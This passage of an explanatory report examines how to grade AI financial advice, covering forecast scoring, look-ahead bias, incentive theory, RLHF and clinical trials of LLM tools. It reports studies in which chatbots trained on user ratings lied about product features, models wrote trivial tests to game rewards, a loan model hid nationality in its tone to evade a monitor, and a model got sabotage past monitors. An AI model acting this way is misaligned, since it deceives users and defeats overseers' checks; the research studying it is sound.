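| The fund will be worth less than it is today | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |
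| She will withdraw some of the money | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Inflation will exceed 3% | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| The transfer will finish within 30 days | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 |

The average is 0.168, and the fall in the fund accounts for most of it.

The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from chance, and no adviser can avoid it. The term (p − q)² penalizes a wrong probability and disappears only when the stated probability p equals the true probability q. An assistant therefore can't expect to gain by overstating its confidence. It could still improve its average score by adding easy forecasts, so a grader should ask every adviser the same questions.

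Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone. With thousands of clients, a grader could soon learn whether the assistant is good at predicting withdrawals and transfer times, which vary from client to client. But inflation is the same for every client, so an inflation forecast is tested only once, however many clients hear it.

The probability that matters most to the saver is the hardest to check in this way. Suppose one assistant says that shares have a 40% chance of losing buying power in any given year, and another says 35%. If yearly returns are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, those figures imply about a 12% and a 4% chance of loss over 22 years. That difference could reasonably change the saver's decision. But if the true annual figure is 40%, a grader would need about 1,500 years of returns to show that the first assistant had the better Brier score, at the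 usual standard of a t-statistic of 2.

A grader can use short-term scores to check whether an assistant understands its clients and the practical details. Using those scores to grade its long-term advice requires assuming that the same skill carries over to events 22 years away.

### Replaying history with an adviser that has read about it

A developer who wants 22 years of results today could ask the assistant to advise a saver in 2004, then look up what happened by 2026. This works for a fixed formula, because the developer can withhold the later data, but an LLM has already been trained on text about those years. If it tells a Japanese saver in December 1989 to avoid Japanese shares, the advice may be based on their high prices at the time or on the crash that followed.

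Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecast or strategy on a past period with knowledge from after that period. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) cites an audit of five LLM trading systems whose Sharpe ratios fell by 51–62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data. Telling a model to ignore later information isn't a reliable solution, because in another study the paper cites, models given that instruction still performed very differently from models that hadn't been trained on it.

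*HindsightBench* is a cheap way to check a particular model. Jia gave 15 models from seven companies monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 to mid-2026, using only figures already published at each date, and asked them to predict the market's direction. Jia then calculated how much more often each model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008 and March 2020, than in 36 calm ones.

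Each snapshot came in four versions: one with its true date and some background, one with only the data and the true date, one with no date or obvious clues to it, and one with a false date five and a half years from the true one. If adding the true date to the same data makes a model's answers about crisis months more pessimistic, the model must be using information about those months from its training. That information is overriding the data if the model's answers about calm data also become pessimistic when the data carries a crisis date.

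| Model | Effect of adding the true date (points) | How far predictions followed a false date over the true one (points) | Named the right year without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 | 0.8 | 18% |

The figures for Llama 3.1 70B in the first two columns are too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the date had a clear effect on 10 of the 11 models from 2025 and 2026, and on none of the three older models for which Jia could measure it. Model size didn't explain the difference.

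Hiding the date doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.5 worked out the right year for every undated snapshot from before Jia's calendar cutoff, so it could still have used what it knew about that year. Jia therefore treats the results without dates as a lower limit on the effect of the models' knowledge.

The test has a weakness, because a date is also legitimate information. An adviser in October 2008 knew what month it was and had just watched the bank Lehman Brothers fail, so they could be pessimistic without hindsight. Jia acknowledges that the models may be recalling the period in general rather than what the market did next. This makes little practical difference for a historical test, because the tester can't separate what people knew then from what the model learned later.

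A tester can avoid the problem by using only events from after the model's knowledge ends, but first has to find out when that is. Jia estimated this date for 12 of the models by asking each one what the market did in a given month and noting when it could no longer recall. The estimates ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of these models had official dates. The estimate was three to eight months earlier than the official date for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for the other. Using one start date for all models would therefore test some of them on months they remember.

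Even if a tester has the right cutoff date, a model whose knowledge ends in October 2025 can be tested on only about a year of clean results, and testing the saver's advice takes 22 years' worth. Jia cites several projects that train models only on text from before a chosen date. A model trained on text up to 2004 could take a fair 22-year test, but it wouldn't be the assistant the saver is using.

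*HindsightBench* is a preprint by a single researcher, Jia, and its main results come from one task. In a smaller check on predictions about government bonds, Jia found the same date effect in all three models tested. The results can also depend on technical settings. When Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at higher numerical precision, the effect of adding the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer clearly different from zero.

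None of this measures pension advice. An assistant that recommends a worldwide share fund to everyone with 20 years to wait might barely change its advice when the date changes. A developer could test this by sending the saver's question dated 1989, 2004 and 2026, then once without a date, and comparing the recommended portfolios.

### The assumption behind each method

| Method | What it assumes | How it could mislead the saver |
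|---|---|---|
| Simulated lives | Future pay and returns will resemble those in the model, and she will follow the advice exactly | Markets do what Japan's did, or she sells in a crash |
| Surrogate index | The advice affects her retirement only through what the trial measured, and past records still apply | A calm six months hides how she reacts to a crash |
| Brier score | Skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones | The assistant predicts transfer times well and misjudges 22 years of market risk |
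| Historical test | The assistant doesn't use knowledge of what came next | It has read about the period |

Agreement between two of these methods may be weaker evidence than it looks. A simulation based on US returns and a historical test on US markets both rely on the same unusually good century for shares, so both would be wrong if the future were more like Japan's past.

The methods can also make up for each other's gaps. Only the trial behind a surrogate index shows what clients do with the advice. If the market falls slightly during that trial, the developer can count how many clients sell and use that rate in the simulation, instead of assuming that everyone follows the advice. The developer can then run the simulation with US returns, with returns from all 39 developed countries, and with a repeat of Japan after 1989. Advice to claim an employer's pension contribution would probably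 come out ahead in all three, but advice to hold 80% in shares instead of 50% would not, so the saver should be told that its value depends on which of those returns she gets.

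## How do approval, results and review of reasoning each shape an adviser?

Once a grade affects a human adviser's pay or a model's training, it also changes how the adviser behaves. The saver's advice could be graded on whether she liked it, how her savings did, or whether a reviewer found the reasoning sound. An adviser who works towards any of these measures for long enough will score better on it, but the advice won't always improve.

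### When should a result affect an adviser's pay?

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives an influential economic answer for human workers. An employer can't see how carefully an agent works, only a result that depends partly on chance. A flat fee gives the agent no reason to work carefully. Paying entirely by result makes the agent bear all the risk from chance, and an agent who dislikes risk will want extra money for that. The best contract lies between the two, and how much pay should respond to a result depends on how strongly the result suggests that the agent was careless.

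In a simplified version with only two ways of working, careful and careless, that strength is

signal = (P(result | careful) − P(result | careless)) / P(result | careful)

A result that is equally likely either way has a signal of 0 and shouldn't affect pay. The earlier examples of sound and unsound advice give these figures:

| | Chance of loss, careful / careless | Signal from a loss | Signal from a gain |
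|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 20% / 35% | −0.75 | +0.19 |
| Market crash | 60% / 75% | −0.25 | +0.38 |
| Careless advice means joining a fraud | 20% / 95% | −3.75 | +0.94 |

An adviser whose client loses money in a crash should therefore face a much smaller penalty than one whose client loses money in an ordinary year. Holmström's example is farm workers, who shouldn't be held responsible for the harvest if a natural disaster destroys it.

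His main finding is that the contract should also use any other information about the agent's work, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect and reveals something that the result doesn't. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) points out that his condition relies on a mathematical shortcut for describing the agent's choice of effort, which isn't always valid. But the basic idea is plausible, and it favours reading the saver's transcript as well as checking her balance.

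Likewise, if a reviewer already has the transcript, the client's balance is worth using only if it reveals something about the adviser's work that the transcript leaves out, such as whether he checked the charges he quoted. If the reviewer could see everything the adviser did, the firm could pay him a fixed fee for careful work and penalise careless work, and his pay wouldn't need to depend on luck in the market.

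Holmström also considers inspecting an agent's work only after a bad result. This costs less than inspecting everything and still gives the agent a reason to be careful. A complaints system works in much the same way, so it can deter bad advice even though it is a poor measure of how much bad advice is given. The deterrent is much weaker if the bad result arrives years after the adviser has retired.

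### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested what happens when people expect to answer for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached a judgement (process accountability). In most of the early experiments, process accountability worked better. In a 1996 study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had people judge other people's attitudes. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because people are told to succeed but given no guidance on how.

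Later studies were more mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports that process accountability improved judgements in simple tasks but not in complex ones, where the clues have to be read in combination. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) stated their finding in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. By contrast, *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study in which people with a process focus made better decisions than people with an outcome focus.

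Most of this research used short laboratory tasks in which chance played little part. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a test much closer to financial advice. Over ten months, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same training in forecasting. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or equally on both.

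Half of the process score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training. The other half came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and including links to sources. Everyone learned how the events turned out, so the groups differed mainly in what they were trying to score well on.

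The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast. These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version described earlier, and lower scores are still better.

| Forecasters scored on | Brier score | Justifications that led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group scored on accuracy did best, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller, about 0.02, and wasn't statistically significant on a second measure of accuracy. People scored on process wrote the most persuasive justifications, but readers who changed their forecasts in response improved their accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. A firm that ranked its advisers by how convincing their reasons were would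 have reversed the groups' order of accuracy.

This is good evidence that answering for results can help even when chance matters. But the forecasters got accuracy scores about three times a month, and Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the benefit would last with fewer chances to learn. A pension adviser who gets one result after 22 years has almost no chances to learn. A 2017 dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, found that accountability in general didn't improve performance on tasks dominated by chance, and sometimes made it worse.

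### How people game each standard

*Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) names two risks that such systems have to balance, "mindless conformity and reckless deviation". Process standards mostly encourage conformity. An adviser who follows the standard procedure can say afterwards that he did everything expected, even if he privately doubted that the procedure suited the client.

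An adviser can also produce evidence of good work without doing the work. In the forecasting tournament, someone could have raised half of the process score by clicking on news stories and pasting links into every justification. The researchers made this harder by not telling forecasters exactly which habits counted, but a financial firm could hardly keep its compliance rules secret from its own advisers. Its files may show that every adviser asked about debts, even though some ignored the answers. Similarly, the trading agents described earlier wrote down how far a price could fall before they were forced to sell, then borrowed just as much as before.

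Outcome standards can encourage recklessness if they reward gains more than they punish losses. Suppose an adviser earns a bonus whenever a client beats the market by at least 10 percentage points in a year. The adviser will never earn it by recommending a fund that tracks the market, but can earn it without any skill by gambling the client's savings on a single volatile company. If the company has the same average return as the market, but a typical gap of 40 points in either direction, the adviser will get the bonus in about 40% of years.

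Punishing losses has the opposite effect. If a scheme penalises an adviser whenever a client's balance falls below the amount she put in, the safest advice for him to give is to hold cash, because a cash balance almost never falls below that amount. But cash was more likely than shares to lose buying power in the 30-year simulations, so the penalty would push the client towards the option that is riskier for her. An adviser under either scheme could also turn away clients who seem likely to do badly whatever he tells them.

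Better measures would fix some of this, for example by adjusting for inflation and risk. But an adviser has several jobs, and no single measure covers them all. Holmström's 2016 prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his work moved from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with many tasks, in firms that also rely heavily on incentives other than money.

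### Training on the user's immediate approval

A language model doesn't want a bonus, but training changes it in a comparable way, by making whatever earned a high score more likely. In RLHF, an evaluator compares two answers and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score R, so that the scores match the evaluators' choices as well as possible. A common assumption is that

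P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it originally wrote.

The evaluator usually chooses between answers right after reading them. This may be fine for a question about grammar, since the evaluator can see whether the answer is right. But the value of advice depends on what happens once someone follows it, so the evaluator has to predict the outcome, and the answer itself influences that prediction. If an assistant tells the saver that shares always recover, she will feel better about her future than if it mentions a one-in-eight chance of loss.

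Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much damage this can do. They trained small chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features. The customer had a requirement, such as an 8K television screen, but could learn about the features only by asking the chatbot. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings.

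The true utility of each conversation depended on what the customer bought:

- 0 if she bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet her requirement
- the lowest price of any product that met the requirement, divided by the price she paid, if it did

A customer who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $1,000 would therefore score 0.67.

In all three settings, satisfaction rose and true utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued. For one shopping chatbot, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

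### Showing evaluators what happened next

Liang and colleagues propose delaying the rating. After the conversation, the simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K. The evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. A false promise can still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't change whether the television is 8K, so the chatbot no longer gains by making it.

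| How the shopping chatbot was trained | Average satisfaction | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| On ratings after a result simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| On ratings after a result simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the smaller model simulated results less accurately, yet most of the benefit remained. A second training method produced a similar pattern, with utility of −0.51 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training on simulated results. Outside shopping, on a set of questions designed to catch made-up facts, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings and was 58% after training on simulated results.

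The team then tested two of the chatbots with 200 real people, each of whom worked through one of ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
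| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so a developer who looked only at these immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction was not significantly related to how well it had served them. The significance tests treated all 200 participants as independent although they shared ten scenarios, so the tests somewhat overstate the certainty of the results, but the differences were large and in the same direction across the scenarios.

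The implications for pensions are less clear. The chatbots were small and are now old, and simulated users supplied all the training ratings. More importantly, the results came at once and involved no luck. Whether the television had an 8K screen was already settled when the chatbot gave its advice, so a reviewer with the product table could have caught the lie immediately without simulating anything. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting uninformed users grade advice, but weaker evidence that a grader needs to see results.

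For the saver, the simulator would have to produce 22 years of market returns and life events, and showing the evaluator only the beginning wouldn't help much. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach the ideal as the simulated period gets longer, but more slowly the more the user cares about the distant future. If the saver values each year 3% less than the year before, one simulated year shows the evaluator 3% of what matters to her, and 22 years show about 49%.

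A single simulated future would also bring back the outcome bias described earlier. But a simulator can produce a thousand futures, and the luck averages out over a thousand ratings. The average is an ex ante grade based on the odds built into the simulator. If those odds come from US history, the training will favour shares for the same reason the simulated lifetimes did.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

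Developers can also reward reasoning directly. Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, while process supervision grades each step of its reasoning. Suppose an assistant says that 0.9% of $100,000 is $9,000, then misplaces a decimal point and tells the saver that her yearly charge will be $900. The final figure is correct, so outcome supervision gives full marks, but process supervision marks the first step wrong.

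The two standard references on giving feedback on each step of reasoning both use mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) proposed the method, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) studied it further. Mathematics and programming also suit outcome supervision. A program can check an answer in seconds, so a developer can reward huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to read the steps, but no program can check advice about the year 2048 this way.

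Rewarding each step doesn't train a model to choose steps only on their own merits, because ordinary reinforcement learning also gives each step credit for the rewards that come later. An adviser could learn to take an early step that looks harmless but makes later steps more likely to be approved. For instance, it might ask the saver leading questions so that she says she is comfortable with risk, and then recommend risky funds that match her answers. A reviewer who checked the questionnaire and the recommendation separately might approve both.

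Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a way to remove the incentive for it. Ordinary training chooses each step to maximise

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the one after) + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces all the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

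reward now + overseer's estimate of how much this step will help later

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that seem sensible to the overseer when the model takes each step. Leading questions would get no extra reward unless the overseer thought they were a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. It received a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

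In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, but learned to pass nationality on through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then rejected the English applicant. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one run, the ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone, so the monitor probably didn't cause this behaviour.

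A summary of a saver's circumstances could be accurate and still influence the financial recommendation through its tone, and a reviewer could miss that influence.

### Do simulated results help or harm?

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing results to evaluators. In a further loan experiment, they scored the rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether that copy made the right decision. The hidden use of nationality came back, because hints that the copy could pick up now earned a reward. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results.

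Both findings can be true, because they concern different faults. A false claim about a television is a single bad step that scores well because the evaluator doesn't know the facts, and seeing the result exposes it. MONA doesn't address that kind of fault, as its inventors acknowledge. The loan trick works because the score depends on a result that the model can influence unnoticed, so grading by the result rewards the trick. If a saver asks one question and gets one answer, there are no later steps to exploit, and MONA amounts to training on an overseer's approval. How well it works then depends on how well informed the overseer is. An assistant that manages her savings for years has many more chances to influence its own later grades.

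Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming the overseer's approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column applies each one to the saver.

| Basis for approval | What the reviewer of the saver's advice would do |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | Approve a step only if it helps a plan the reviewer could carry out alone |
| The overseer's forecast of the step's value | Judge whether moving to the share fund is likely to help her |
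| A stronger predictor's forecast | Ask a research team or a prediction market |
| A simulation in which the overseer continues | Make her later decisions in a simulated market |
| A simulation in which the AI continues | Let the assistant make those decisions |
| Real results | Wait until 2048, which is ordinary training again |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. The third has a less obvious danger, because traders in a prediction market would forecast that a model will score well whether or not it does so honestly.

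### Does review limit an adviser to what its reviewers understand?

The main objection to training on review is that reviewers will reject good ideas they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played what is now known as Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand.

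An adviser trained on reviewers' approval can become somewhat better at planning than the reviewers themselves, since it is usually easier to recognise a good plan than to come up with one. But the adviser will adopt any belief that all the reviewers share. For example, trustees once considered long-term bonds ideal, and a panel of them would have trained an assistant to recommend those bonds.

This objection favours training on results only if the results can correct the reviewers. In Go they can, because the rules define winning exactly and a program can play millions of games. But choices between shares and cash made in 2026 will produce only one shared result, in 2048, and a developer can't train on that. The practical alternative is to simulate results, but a simulator is limited by the beliefs of whoever chose its returns. Someone who expected bonds to stay safe would have built that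 assumption into the simulator too.

The objection is much stronger for the parts of advice that produce many quick and separate results. An assistant might discover from thousands of cases that clients complete a pension transfer more often if it gives them one instruction at a time, even though every reviewer prefers a full explanation. An assistant trained only on the reviewers' approval would miss that improvement.

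A developer can combine methods. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts actual rewards for the next few steps and uses the overseer's forecast for everything after them. For the saver, the actual rewards could cover whether the transfer went through without a penalty, and a reviewer's forecast could cover the next 22 years. In their simplest setting, where a program pushed blocks around a grid, counting more steps tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. A developer would have to find the right number of steps by experiment and check for cheating that the measured score doesn't show.

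In January 2025, the researchers who proposed MONA thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to monitor models more closely first. That advice is now harder to rely on, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes got sabotage past its monitors when testers told it to try. But nobody in these experiments trained a financial adviser with MONA, so it is still unknown how much good advice it would lose and how much manipulation it would prevent.

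## What happened when AI advice was followed to its results?

No study has tracked the results of an AI's pension advice through to retirement, but researchers have tracked the results of AI advice in medicine, business and personal life for two weeks to five months. In several of these trials, reviewers preferred the AI-assisted decisions or people readily followed the advice, yet average results barely changed. A grader needs to know why, and in particular whether the advice had no benefit or one too small to detect.

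### Process and outcome in medicine

Medicine has a standard vocabulary for this problem. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian divided measures of care into structure (what a clinic has, such as trained staff and equipment), process (what the staff do, such as taking a history and ordering the right test) and outcome (what happens to the patient's health). For the saver's assistant, structure would include access to current fund charges, process would include asking about her debts, and outcome would be how her retirement turns out.

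Donabedian regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of whether care works, but recognised that they can arrive late and be affected by factors other than care. Process measures largely avoid both problems, but they are useful only if the process improves health.

Courts judge doctors mainly by process. American courts generally ask whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances. The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether relaxants were worth the risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted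 practice must withstand logical analysis. This gives patients some protection against mistakes shared by the whole profession, like the trustees' old faith in bonds.

### Better decisions, but too few patients

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years. Its AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it.

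*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent physicians who read the visit notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so an independent test would be useful.

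Researchers outside both companies then led a randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who together saw 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians then decided which patients had had a treatment failure, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, this was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' results.

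The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds with the tool to the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The last row suggests fewer failures with the tool, although the raw rate was slightly higher with it, at 2.2% compared with 2.0%. The two results probably differ because the two groups of clinicians worked in different places. Clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients at one clinic and only 90 of the 675 at another.

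Suppose a clinic with sicker patients has a failure rate of 4% without the tool and 3% with it, and a second clinic has rates of 1% and 0.75%. If three-quarters of the patients seen with the tool attend the first clinic, but only a quarter of those seen without it do, the overall rates are 2.4% with the tool and 1.8% without it. The tool looks worse overall even though it helps in both clinics. The odds ratio of 0.77 adjusts for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the separate estimates for each clinic favoured the tool in 14 of the 16.

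The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible, and that is about what we would expect from the process ratings. In the earlier study, the tool prevented roughly one treatment error every 14 visits, or 72 per 1,000. If one in 20 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure (an invented figure), the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so it would probably have missed a benefit that small.

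Two weeks may also have been too short. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician, Njeri, credits the tool with alerting her to a child's condition that may need surgery. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. The harm from such a mistake could easily take longer than 14 days to appear. But this is one case, and Njeri can't be certain what she would have done without the tool.

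The effect on spending was easier to detect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. A clinic could reasonably keep the tool for the savings alone, though Agweyu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance and didn't count every cost.

### When reviewers see only the notes

The improved ratings may partly reflect better note-taking. A clinician who writes more down looks more careful to a reviewer, even if she treats the patient the same way. In Korom and colleagues' study, history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. Treatment errors were 22% lower with the tool when GPT-4.1 graded the visits, but 13% lower when physicians did.

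*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) got round this problem by having physicians examine the patients themselves. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both of the health worker's plans. For 491 patients, the physician received the two plans in random order without labels. Nobody was treated according to the health workers' plans, so the study has no patient outcomes, but the physicians knew things about the patients that the notes left out.

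After getting the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They said after 95% of visits that the LLM had helped them provide better care. Three academic doctors who read only the written records for 59 patients also preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those 59 patients saw much less improvement in the plans.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
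|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the records | 63% | 16 points fewer |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points fewer, within the margin of error |

These patients aren't typical. Abaluck and colleagues chose them because the physicians had judged the original plan especially harmful or had seen a big change between the two plans. Across the wider group, the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. Laboratory tests supported their scepticism. After reading the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, and only one came back positive, a lower rate than the 11% among all the patients screened.

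The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians who met the patients may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for these patients. Untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke, so this disagreement is hard to settle quickly.

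A tester could use the same design for financial advice. A reviewer who has only the transcript can't tell what the saver would have said if the assistant had asked better questions. A human adviser could interview her separately, write a recommendation, and compare it with the assistant's. That would cost more than reading transcripts, but it would reveal missing facts without waiting until 2048.

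### Advice carried out badly, or not at all

The small effect on patients in the Kenyan trial may reflect how clinicians used the tool as much as the quality of its advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and didn't follow it in the rest. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified just 28.4% of the time.

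People also struggle to pick out the good advice. In Nigeria, 53% of the LLM's recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and 58% of those they followed would have had this effect. They chose only slightly better than chance, so human oversight did little to separate good advice from bad.

A trial among Kenyan business owners suggests that these choices can reverse the effect of advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment with 640 owners, whose businesses ranged from farms to internet cafés. Half could consult a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp, and the rest received standard training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of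 the researchers works.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, still reports an average effect on revenue and profit that can't be distinguished from zero. But the average seems to combine opposite effects. In a working-paper version, Otis and colleagues estimated that owners who were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. If the groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of 3.5%, which is hard to detect when profits vary a lot. Each estimate uses only part of the sample, so the exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them.

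The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the gap to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. A grader who read the transcripts might therefore have given both groups' advice the same mark.

That mark could still be too high. Suppose the assistant gives every restaurant owner the same five ideas, including a price cut. An owner with healthy profits can afford to try the cut and reverse it, but a struggling owner may lose money she needs for rent. An adviser who considered each client's circumstances, as the British suitability rules require, would have warned her. The results would reveal this fault in the process, and a reviewer could then look for it in future transcripts.

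### Following advice without lasting benefit

In other cases, people say they followed the advice but end up no better off. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in the UK, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered further questions.

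At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% followed it. Yet people who discussed a personal problem had no lasting advantage over the hobby group on a combined score from ten well-being questionnaires. Their well-being was slightly lower just after the conversation, but that difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

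A small sample probably doesn't explain the result, because the estimate was fairly precise. The comparison group matters more. GPT-4o gave these people advice about their hobbies, and most of them said they followed it, so the trial compared two kinds of conversation and can't show whether either was better than none. The outcome was also very broad. Someone might use the advice to settle a dispute with her manager but not feel happier in general three weeks later.

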